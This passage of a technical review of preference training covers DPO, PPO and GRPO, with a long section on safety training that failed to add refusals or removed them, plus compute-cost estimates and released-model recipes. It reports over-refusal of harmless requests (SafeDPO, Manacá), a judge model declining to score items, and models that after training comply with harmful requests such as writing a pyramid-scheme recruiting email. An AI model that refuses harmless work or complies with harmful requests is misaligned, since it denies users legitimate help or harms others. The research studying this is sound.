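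Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO for over-refusal on the XSTest benchmark. In their conference slides, they describe the method's strict safety as coming "at the cost of conservativeness". The ideal SafeDPO model would have no reason to refuse harmless requests, so the caution probably comes from how the trained network generalises. Many of the swapped pairs train it to prefer a refusal to a detailed answer, and it may apply that preference to harmless prompts with similar wording.

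## Cases where preference training failed to add refusals or removed them

Most of the safety experiments so far made models safer, but sometimes also less helpful. In a few reported cases, training meant to add refusals added none or removed some. General training for helpfulness has also reduced refusals that a model already had.

A single case can disprove a general rule, such as that training a model to prefer refusals makes it refuse more, but it can't show how often the rule fails. It is also weak evidence about why the rule failed unless the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

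### Refusal training that lowered the refusal rate

Razin and colleagues trained two released chat models with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The experiment used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, with 15% held back for testing:

1. The model wrote two answers to each prompt.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal.
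3. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one.
4. The model trained on these pairs with DPO for one epoch, with a beta of 0.1.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and those for the test prompts fell by similar amounts. In one example, Llama had twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO, it wrote the email. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues used IPO instead of DPO.

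The damage took only about 12 updates, from about 370 training pairs in batches of 32. Of five candidate learning rates, the run used the highest at which the loss still fell over the epoch, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

### Two refusals in one pair

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Such a pair trains the model to favour one wording of a refusal over another, but doesn't train it to refuse rather than comply. Similar answers also tend to cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training. In this case, some of the probability lost by the chosen refusals shifted to harmful answers.

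The more reliably a model refuses, the more of its own pairs will look like this, so an already-aligned model is more exposed than an SFT model that refuses only sometimes.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of non-refusals. Refusal rates fell both times, which suggests that the similarity of the answers was the cause.

They used their CHES similarity score to find the problem pairs, adjusting it for length because the raw score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. Pairs with two answers of the same type generally scored higher than mixed pairs, although the score doesn't use the refusal labels.

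They then compared three remedies. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers.

| Training | Effect on refusals | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | Large fall | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | No fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs, always a refusal over a non-refusal | No fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
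| DPO on the 5% of original pairs with the lowest scores | Larger rise than with the SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The filtered run used 5% of the data, about 18 pairs, so it also involved far less training. Less training alone could explain a smaller fall in refusals, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

The chosen answers lost probability even in the filtered run, where refusals became more common, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability is not a reliable sign of lost safety.

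### Refusal training that worked

Later papers tend to cite this result rather than repeat it. Several related experiments found that DPO on safety data did increase refusals.

*MCP Safety Training* (2025) concerns the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Its researchers trained released chat models on 4,410 preference pairs to refuse requests that look harmless but would misuse those tools. DPO improved most of the models. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives average refusal rates for a similar experiment:

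| Model | Before training | After DPO | After SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15% | 31% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% |

The gains are modest, and the last model barely changed. But none of the four models lost many refusals, perhaps because they rarely refused these requests to begin with. A model that usually complies produces few pairs in which both responses are refusals.

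Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied supervised fine-tuning on general instructions to base models from eight families, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF preference pairs. DPO and SafeDPO greatly reduced harmful answers, but the models refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In Gemma-2, the chosen answers also became less probable during training.

Displacement can therefore occur whether safety improves or worsens. In addition to displacement, the failure that Razin and colleagues found probably requires both a model that already refuses often and preference pairs in which the two responses are similar.

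### Filtering, better pairs and other losses

Filtering can remove useful data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a test of CHES filtering on UltraFeedback, a dataset mostly about general helpfulness. Ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Keeping only the 90% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores reduced this to 8.1%, and keeping only half reduced it to 6.2%. Filtering looks better suited to a narrow set of refusal data than to a general preference dataset.

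Developers can instead build pairs with more contrast, but the source of the answers also matters. *More is Less* (2025) compared several ways of making safety pairs from the same 10,000 prompts. The safest models came from pairs in which the model generated both answers and a reward model ranked them. Using a stronger model's answers as the chosen ones gave the worst results.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Razin and colleagues that models lost refusals after training on pairs they had written themselves, but not after training on pairs written by other models. The two results are compatible if a good pair needs both a clear difference in safety and a chosen answer that the model could plausibly write.

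*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to train a model to refuse unsafe requests while keeping its other skills. The developers used a system prompt to make their SFT model refuse an unsafe request, then paired that refusal with the model's ordinary answer. They had also tried training on refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability, but this raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget other skills.

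Other researchers change the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little displacement when the DPO loss included an SFT term. That study did not run the same training without the term, so it can't show how much the term contributed.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's loss, Suan, penalises each answer for moving away from its original probability in either direction. The penalty for one answer is:

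β × ln cosh( ½ × ln(p/q) )

Under DPO, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give the same loss as −1 and −6. The Suan penalty, before multiplying by beta, is 1.29 for the first pair and 2.43 for the second, so Suan penalises the model more when both answers lose probability. In experiments, Suan came close to DPO on safety without the loss of quality or the extra refusals. These experiments used SFT models, so they don't show whether Suan would protect a finished chat model trained on pairs of refusals.

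Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object to discarding pairs of similar answers. Their method uses these pairs by trying small random changes to the model's output layer and moving towards those that make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. They judged it mainly by win rates, which don't measure whether a model keeps its refusals.

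### Three failed attempts on a Portuguese model

Manacá-1B is a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model built at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report three attempts to use DPO to make the model refuse harmful requests. The first two used an earlier version of the model.

| Attempt | Preference pairs | Result |
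|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese text collection, with no answers from the model itself | No improvement |
| 2 | A good refusal over the model's own harmful answer | No refusals on 16 new harmful requests |
| 3 | Public datasets, including about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers | No improvement |

The second attempt looked successful during training. By the end of its longer run, the model favoured the chosen answer in almost every training pair, and the average margin was 1.03. Menezes and colleagues call this margin perfect, though margins have no upper limit. The model still didn't refuse, even on four of its own training prompts. (The report's wording is "complied 0/4", but the context makes clear that it means refusals.)

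The chosen answers became more probable during training, so likelihood displacement does not explain this failure. Their average implicit reward was +0.85, which at a beta of 0.1 means they became about 4,900 times as probable as before. Refusals can still be rare after such an increase. If a model had refused once in 100 million answers, it would now refuse about once in 20,000.

Menezes and colleagues suggest that DPO can fail to add refusals because of how it scores answers. During training, the model scores each word of a refusal given the words before it. When it writes freely, it has to generate the first word itself, and if it starts by complying, it never reaches the part of the refusal that training made more likely.

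They also suggest that a small dataset can't overcome a strong tendency to comply. This explanation fits the second attempt better than the third, which used far more data. The report gives no training figures for the third attempt, so it could have failed for another reason, such as a learning rate that was too low.

### What worked for Manacá

The team switched to supervised fine-tuning on refusals. The final mixture had 1,539 refusals, 1,700 general examples, and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, including requests about helping someone in a crisis.

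A model trained on an earlier mixture with only 200 general examples refused all 16 harmful test requests but also half of the 34 harmless ones. With the final mixture, the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1 to 3% before this stage, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Its score for following instructions exactly fell from 27.8% to 22.2%.

The result shows that the model could learn to refuse. It doesn't show that SFT is generally better than DPO for safety, because the two methods used different data and training settings.

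A problem with the AI judge also misled the team, although it did not cause the DPO failures. The team used Claude to grade answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, which has six safety items. Claude declined to score two of them, whatever the answer said. The software left those two items out of the average without warning, as it had in eight earlier evaluations.

On the four remaining items, Manacá scored 9.00 and a rival model, Tucano2-qwen, scored 9.75, even though Tucano2-qwen refused only 70.6% of the 218 harmful requests. The team now reports how many items the judge scored and how many it declined to score.

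### Helpfulness training on a model that already refuses

DPO intended only to make a model more helpful can remove refusals as a side effect. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using copies of OLMo-2-1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. All then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

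The table shows how many percentage points of refusal DPO removed on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Ordinary web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Before DPO, the two models differed by only about one point on refusals, general ability and instruction following, so tests of the SFT models did not predict that one would lose more refusals than the other. The safety text also had to come last, because most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues put ordinary web text after it.

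A lower learning rate reduced the loss of refusals. The loss was not specific to DPO, since it also occurred with GRPO. After GRPO training on a simple arithmetic task, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model trained on web text last and by 6.1 points in the model trained on safety text last.

These are small models from an early point in pre-training. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment after about 4 trillion tokens, the safety text's advantage shrank to about half a point. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and an automatic classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

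### Why refusals are easy to lose

Most research on this question uses supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on only harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of those versions.

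Cao and colleagues tested whether these models could still recognise harmful requests by training a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the user's request, the classifier still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. Just before the model began its answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones. The models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it led to a refusal less often.

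Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while general knowledge suffered much less. The last layers became much more sensitive to small changes in the weights that affect refusals. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that the model had not lost the underlying knowledge. LoRA reduced the damage from small datasets but gave less protection with larger ones.

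In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) build on earlier findings that refusals can depend on a few thousand neurons. Their defence gradually switches those neurons off while preference training teaches the rest of the model to refuse. The trained models resisted a wide range of attempts to bypass their safety training. The study excludes deliberate fine-tuning to remove safety, so it does not show that the refusals would survive further training.

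An older explanation is "elasticity". *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that further training tends to pull an aligned model back towards what it learned in pre-training, which uses far more data than alignment. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the theory also predicts that more deeply aligned models revert faster.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while the same amount of training on maths problems or medical questions mostly left them intact. A general tendency to revert towards pre-training behaviour therefore does not fully explain the results, because the content of the new data also mattered.

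### Testing the answers a model writes

The failure did not show in the training figures in either of the main cases. The DPO loss fell while Razin and colleagues' models refused less and less often, and Manacá's margin and accuracy rose while its behaviour stayed the same. These figures measure how a model ranks answers it is given. To test whether training made it safer, developers need to have it write its own answers to harmful requests before and after training, including requests that were not in the training data.

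Testing whether a model refuses a request takes more than one answer, because models sample their words at random. A model that refuses every request nine times out of ten has an average refusal rate of 90%, but may answer all of them if asked repeatedly. In *MCP Safety Training*, average refusal rates after DPO were 3.8 times as high as the strict rates, which count only consistent refusals.

Automatic refusal counts also need checking by hand. Manacá's test counted six answers to harmful requests as non-refusals. Menezes and colleagues read them and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

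## The compute cost of DPO and of reinforcement learning

DPO needs less compute than PPO because it trains one network instead of two and doesn't generate answers during training. Estimates of the difference vary widely. Reinforcement learning used 1.4 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in one 2026 measurement and about five to ten times as many in another. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers ran and counted.

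### Counting operations

The compute needed to train a model depends largely on its number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens it processes, T. In a forward pass, the model computes the probability of each token, using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of about 2PT operations.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. It takes about 4PT operations because it computes gradients for both the signals between layers and the parameters. A forward and backward pass together take about 6PT. With LoRA, the total is closer to 4PT because most parameters stay fixed and don't need gradients.

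Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, calculated in detail the compute needed for PPO, GRPO and DPO. Their formula includes an extra term for attention, the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones. In a common design with layers 4,096 numbers wide, attention adds about 2% to the compute for a forward pass over 1,000 tokens, but about 65% over 32,000. The simple count is therefore accurate enough for chat answers but too low for very long chains of reasoning.

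SFT on the chosen answers takes 6PT operations. DPO takes 8PT, because it trains the model on the chosen and rejected answers (6PT) and also runs the reference model on them (2PT). T is also about twice as large for DPO, because each pair has two answers and the model processes the prompt with each one. If the answers are equally long, DPO on a preference pair takes about 2.7 times as many operations as SFT on its chosen answer.

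The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its scores once and store them. Each training pass then takes 6PT operations. Over three epochs, this reduces the total from 24PT to 20PT. It saves nothing in a one-epoch run, because the reference model still has to score every answer once.

PPO needs more passes over each answer:

1. The model that wrote the answer computes the probability of each token (2PT). PPO uses these "old-policy" probabilities to limit how far an update can move the model.
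2. The critic estimates the expected reward at each token (2PT).
3. The language model, or actor, trains on the answer (6PT).
4. The critic trains on it too (6PT).

These passes take 16PT. The reference model and the reward model add 2PT each, and generating the answer adds roughly 2PT. The next table gives the whole count in multiples of PT, assuming all the networks are the same size.

| Pass | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
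|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Old-policy probabilities | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Critic's estimates | – | – | – | 2 |
| Reference model | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward model | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Training the language model | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Training the critic | – | – | – | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 14 | 22 |

Besta and colleagues' table omits the old-policy pass, so its total is 14PT rather than the 16PT in the list above. For DPO, the table twice lists the forward pass of the model being trained, which would bring the total to 10PT, but the formula in their summary counts it once and gives 8PT.

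PPO can also train several times on each batch of answers. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four passes per batch, which would raise PPO's total from 22PT to 58PT.

### Cost per prompt

The methods also use different numbers of answers per prompt. As an example, an 8-billion-parameter model might be trained on 10,000 prompts, with each prompt and answer totalling 500 tokens. An Nvidia A100 GPU can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training, which sets a lower limit on how long the computation takes.

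| Method | Answers per prompt | Operations | Shortest possible time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 13 minutes |
| DPO | 2 | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 34 minutes |
| PPO | 1 | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 47 minutes |
| GRPO | 8 | 44.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 hours |

Real runs take considerably longer because GPUs rarely get near their peak speed. Comparing methods by compute per token can also mislead. In the table, GRPO takes fewer operations per token than PPO, but about five times as many per prompt with eight answers to each prompt.

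The starting model does not directly affect these figures, since a base model and an Instruct model of the same size need the same number of operations per token. However, a developer who starts from a released Instruct model can skip the SFT stage. With Zephyr's 200,000 conversations and 64,000 preference pairs, one pass of SFT would account for just over half of the combined operations of SFT and DPO if all the texts were equally long.

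### Why generation takes so long

Generating an answer takes few operations but a lot of time, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes through the network. During training, the whole answer is already available, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel.

To generate each token, the GPU has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16GB at two bytes per parameter, and an A100 reads about 2,000GB per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds. Generating a 500-token answer therefore takes about 4 seconds, while a single forward pass over the finished answer could take less than 0.03 seconds.

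Developers reduce this gap by generating many answers at once, so that the GPU reads the parameters once for all of them. GPU memory limits how many answers it can generate together. The model stores intermediate results for every previous token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. For a standard model with 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, the cache for 1,000 tokens takes up about 0.5GB, so 100 answers of that length need more than 50GB. Many newer models have smaller caches.

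Answers also vary in length. If most answers in a batch end after 300 tokens and one continues to 4,000, much of the hardware may be idle until the last one finishes. Besta and colleagues therefore caution that generation need not be the bottleneck of the whole system. The reward model can start scoring finished answers while others are still in progress, or the software can generate new answers while the model trains on earlier ones. The first technique uses more memory, and the second trains the model on answers from a slightly older version of itself.

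Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, provide indirect evidence of how long generation takes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with a form of PPO that freezes the critic and uses it to supply the rewards. By the count above, freezing the critic should remove about a third of the operations in their setup, which had no reference or reward model. Their method used 19% fewer GPU-hours than ordinary PPO when both had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The time saving was probably smaller than the reduction in operations because freezing the critic doesn't speed up generation.

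The 19% figure also excludes the earlier PPO run that produced the critic. That run used about 560,000 answers, compared with about 317,000 in the run with the frozen critic.

DPO avoids generation only if someone else has already written and rated the answers. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct setup, generating and scoring the five answers to each prompt would take about 20 operations per parameter for each token of answer length, if the scoring model were the same size as the model being trained. DPO training on the resulting pair takes 16. Preparing the data therefore more than doubles the total operations, and may increase the total time by a larger factor because generation is slow.

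### Which models have to fit in memory

SFT needs one network in memory and DPO needs two, or one if the developers have stored the reference scores. GRPO needs three if it uses a reward model, and PPO needs four. The networks in training take up far more space than the frozen ones, because the software also has to store gradients and the optimiser's records. A common setup uses about 16 bytes for each parameter in training and 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. For 8-billion-parameter networks, that gives:

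| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Language model | None | 128GB |
| DPO | Language model | Reference | 144GB |
| GRPO | Language model | Reference, reward model | 160GB |
| PPO | Language model, critic | Reference, reward model | 288GB |

These totals leave out the KV cache and the intermediate results stored for the backward pass. With LoRA, the original weights stay frozen, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs little more than 16GB for its weights. Switching off the matrices that LoRA adds also restores the original model, which can then serve as the reference, so DPO doesn't need a second copy.

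Huang and colleagues measured memory and time for full training on eight A100 GPUs with 80GB each. They didn't time DPO.

| Model and method | Memory per GPU | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PPO | 79.0GB | 70.2 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, GRPO | 64.4GB | 57.9 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PPO | 41.4GB | 23.0 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 28.2GB | 22.2 seconds |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, PPO used almost all the memory on each of the eight GPUs. GRPO used about 117GB less in total, close to the 128GB calculated for the critic. The memory figures for the two model sizes aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had to split the larger model more thoroughly across the GPUs to make it fit.

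GRPO took less time per step than PPO for both models, even though it generated five answers to each prompt. For the smaller model, the difference was less than a second. These times don't show which method would reach a given level of quality sooner.

### Measured training runs

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO on a task in which a model reads two accounts of the same topic and extracts the passages that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. They trained Instruct models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, using LoRA for every method. The paper gives estimated times for three epochs without specifying which model size they refer to:

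| Method | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One H100 | 11.0 hours | 11 |
| DPO | One H100 | 32.6 hours | 33 |
| GRPO | Two to four H100s | About 80 hours | 160 to 320 |

DPO took three times as long as SFT, which matches the operation count for LoRA. For each token of answer length, DPO needs 12 operations per parameter for a pair of answers, and SFT needs 4 for a single answer. Thakkar and colleagues measured a larger ratio of 4 to 4.5 on an A100, also with LoRA or QLoRA.

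GRPO used five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO. It generated eight answers to each prompt and scored them with a program, so the count gives an expected ratio of about 6.7, assuming equally long answers.

The other direct measurement shows a much smaller difference. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) trained every weight of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight 80GB A100 GPUs. DPO took 48 GPU-hours to reach a 65% win rate on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and PPO took 67, including generation, or 1.4 times as many.

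The ratio is more useful than the hours. According to the same paper, DPO processed 3.6 billion tokens of preference data before it reached the target. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take at least 135 hours on an A100 at peak speed, even without a reference model, so the hours and the token count cannot both mean what the paper states.

A ratio of 1.4 is also lower than expected. PPO used 3.3 billion tokens, slightly fewer than DPO, but at 22 operations per parameter for each token, it should have needed about 2.5 times as much compute as DPO. The paper doesn't say whether the 67 hours include training the reward model.

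PPO was also less reliable. Two of its ten runs crashed because the model moved too far from the reference model or the calculations produced invalid numbers. A developer who has to repeat failed runs needs more compute than a single successful run uses.

### Why published ratios differ so much

Some comparisons mix LoRA with full training. Raghavendra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA in about one L40S-hour per 10,000 examples, while Saeidi and colleagues fully trained a 7-billion-parameter model in about five to eight A100-hours per 10,000 examples. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning. Comparing a LoRA run of DPO with a full run of PPO would overstate the savings from DPO, because some of them would come from LoRA.

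The amount of computing done in a GPU-hour varies. An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100 for this kind of work, so ten hours on an H100 can represent far more training than ten hours on an A100. Even on the same GPU, training time depends on the software, particularly how efficiently it generates responses.

The comparison also depends on whether the unit is a token or a prompt. PPO takes 2.75 times as many operations as DPO per token, but only 1.4 times as many per prompt if it generates one answer and DPO has two. (The match with Abas and colleagues' ratio is a coincidence, since they measured the time to reach a target.) GRPO's compute per prompt rises in proportion to the number of answers it samples.

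Some studies also leave out part of the process. PPO needs a reward model and DPO needs preference pairs. A comparison favours DPO if the pairs already exist but the reward model still has to be trained, and favours PPO if the reward model exists but the pairs still have to be collected.

### Does reinforcement learning give better models?

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO could match or beat PPO on models of up to six billion parameters. The following year, Shusheng Xu and others questioned this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Huang and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that methods trained on fixed data fall short of online reinforcement learning.

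Abas and colleagues compared DPO and PPO from the same supervised starting point on six tasks, using 200 examples of each for human evaluation:

| Task | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 34.1% | 35.5% |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Factual questions | 45.0% | 45.4% |
| Summaries (win rate) | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue (win rate) | 64.7% | 67.9% |

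PPO did better on all six, but by no more than 3.2 points. With 200 examples, each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so no single difference is convincing. PPO's lead on all six is better evidence that it had a small advantage.

The results were more mixed when Huang and colleagues started from released Instruct models:

| Training | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 |
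|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.60 | 12.6% | 17.1% | 6.90 | 20.6% | 34.4% |
| DPO | 6.30 | 16.3% | 26.8% | 7.01 | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 6.31 | 21.8% | 27.2% | 7.53 | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 6.55 | 19.4% | 19.6% | 7.55 | 36.3% | 35.0% |

Both reinforcement-learning methods beat DPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO was clearly best for Llama and almost level with GRPO for Mistral. None of the three methods improved Mistral's MT-Bench score. So for an already-aligned model, how much the extra computing helps depends heavily on the benchmark.

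### Fresh answers and the choice of algorithm

PPO uses a different algorithm from ordinary DPO, and it trains on answers that the current model has just generated. Online DPO separates these two differences by applying the DPO loss to newly generated answers. In an intermediate approach, often called semi-online training, the model generates new answers only from time to time. The iterative DPO described earlier is an example.

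*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares offline and online methods on Qwen2-7B after SFT. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the answers during training. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each method's best checkpoint to the SFT model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
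|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 8.2 points on average. Replacing online DPO with GRPO added another 1.5, and PPO did worse than online DPO. In this experiment, fresh answers helped much more than switching from DPO to reinforcement learning.

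He and colleagues' own method samples four answers to each prompt, scores them and trains on them with a weighted version of the SFT loss. It had a higher average win rate (92.4%) than any of the reinforcement-learning methods. Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, but the result also shows that freshly sampled answers can be useful without PPO or GRPO.

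The experiment did not give each method the same amount of compute. Online DPO ran for five epochs on every task, while PPO and GRPO ran for one epoch on summaries and two on the other tasks. With the usual two answers per prompt, online DPO would have trained on ten answers to each prompt. GRPO, with four answers per prompt, would have trained on four or eight, and PPO, which normally generates one, would have trained on one or two. PPO may therefore have done badly partly because it trained on far fewer answers.

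PPO's settings also had a large effect. On the helpfulness task, He and colleagues added a second penalty that keeps each update close to the current model. In a separate evaluation with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, this raised PPO's win rate from 80.9% to 90.4%. The improvement is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table, so a weak PPO result may be due more to the setup than to PPO itself.

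Online DPO saves much less compute over reinforcement learning than ordinary DPO does. It has to generate answers, score them, run the reference model on them and train on them, which takes about 12 operations per parameter for each token if the scoring model is the same size as the model being trained. GRPO takes 14. The main remaining saving comes from the number of answers, because online DPO can work with two per prompt, while GRPO usually samples more.

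A large judge model can use more compute than the training itself. Qwen2-72B-Instruct needs about 144 billion operations to read one token, while a full DPO step on a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 56 billion per token. In He and colleagues' experiment, judging each pair of answers once would therefore take about 2.6 times as many operations as training on it. Developers can avoid most of this computation where a simple program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

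Semi-online training is easier to organise because the reward model doesn't have to stay in memory while the language model trains, but the answers become less representative of the current model as each round goes on. In Xiong and colleagues' maths experiments, PPO and GRPO still beat iterative DPO when all the methods used the model's own answers.

### When the cheapest method works best

Extra computing is least useful when the developers already have the correct answers. On Hossain and Karmaker's extraction task, SFT was both the cheapest method and the most accurate. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 100 that counts both missing passages and wrong ones:

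| Training | Passages that agree | Passages that conflict | Only in the first text | Only in the second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| SFT | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| GRPO | 55.6 | 39.5 | 74.6 | 77.5 |

GRPO scored well above DPO but used several times as much compute, and it never matched SFT. With SFT, the model learned directly from a complete list of the correct passages. With GRPO, it had to find them by trial and error, and the single score for each attempt gave it little information about which passages to add or remove.

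DPO's training data also included the correct list, as the chosen answer, but the rejected answer contained most of the same items. As with answer formats, the loss gives only a weak signal about anything the two answers share. DPO even lowered the score for conflicting passages.

The training settings may have exaggerated SFT's lead. SFT's learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, and the rejected answers for DPO came from a much smaller model or from deliberate changes to the correct list. Pairs built from Qwen's own mistakes might have been more useful for DPO training.

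## What the recipes of released models show

Most of the experiments so far change one training step and keep the rest fixed. Developers of a finished model have to combine many steps, and some describe the full sequence in a technical report. These recipes show where developers place DPO and how much compute the whole pipeline uses.

Recipes are observational evidence, because a team picks its data, methods and settings together and rarely publishes results for the alternatives it rejected. A good model trained with DPO therefore doesn't show that DPO was the best choice for that stage, or that the model needed it at all. The published recipes also come from a minority of developers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the strongest open models are usually released as weights, without the data, code or recipe.

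### Llama 3: six rounds of SFT and DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta post-trained Llama 3, a family with up to 405 billion parameters, in six rounds. In each round, people compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model picked the best of several sampled answers for SFT. Meta then applied DPO, which did not use the reward model. The DPO pairs came mainly from the most recent rounds, which kept them close to what the current model would write.

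Meta also tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and did better, particularly on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Meta's report gives no scores comparing the two, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how well Meta had tuned PPO.

Meta excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a turn from the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so including them pushes their probability up and down at once, which could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta also added an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2. Both changes address the problem with shared text seen in Zephyr's DPO-only model, and Meta needed them even though its models had already been through SFT.

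### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3: reinforcement learning comes last

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem, so no reward model is needed.

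The institute kept this order for Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main products: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The team also published scores after each stage and for several alternatives it rejected, which makes this recipe more informative than most.

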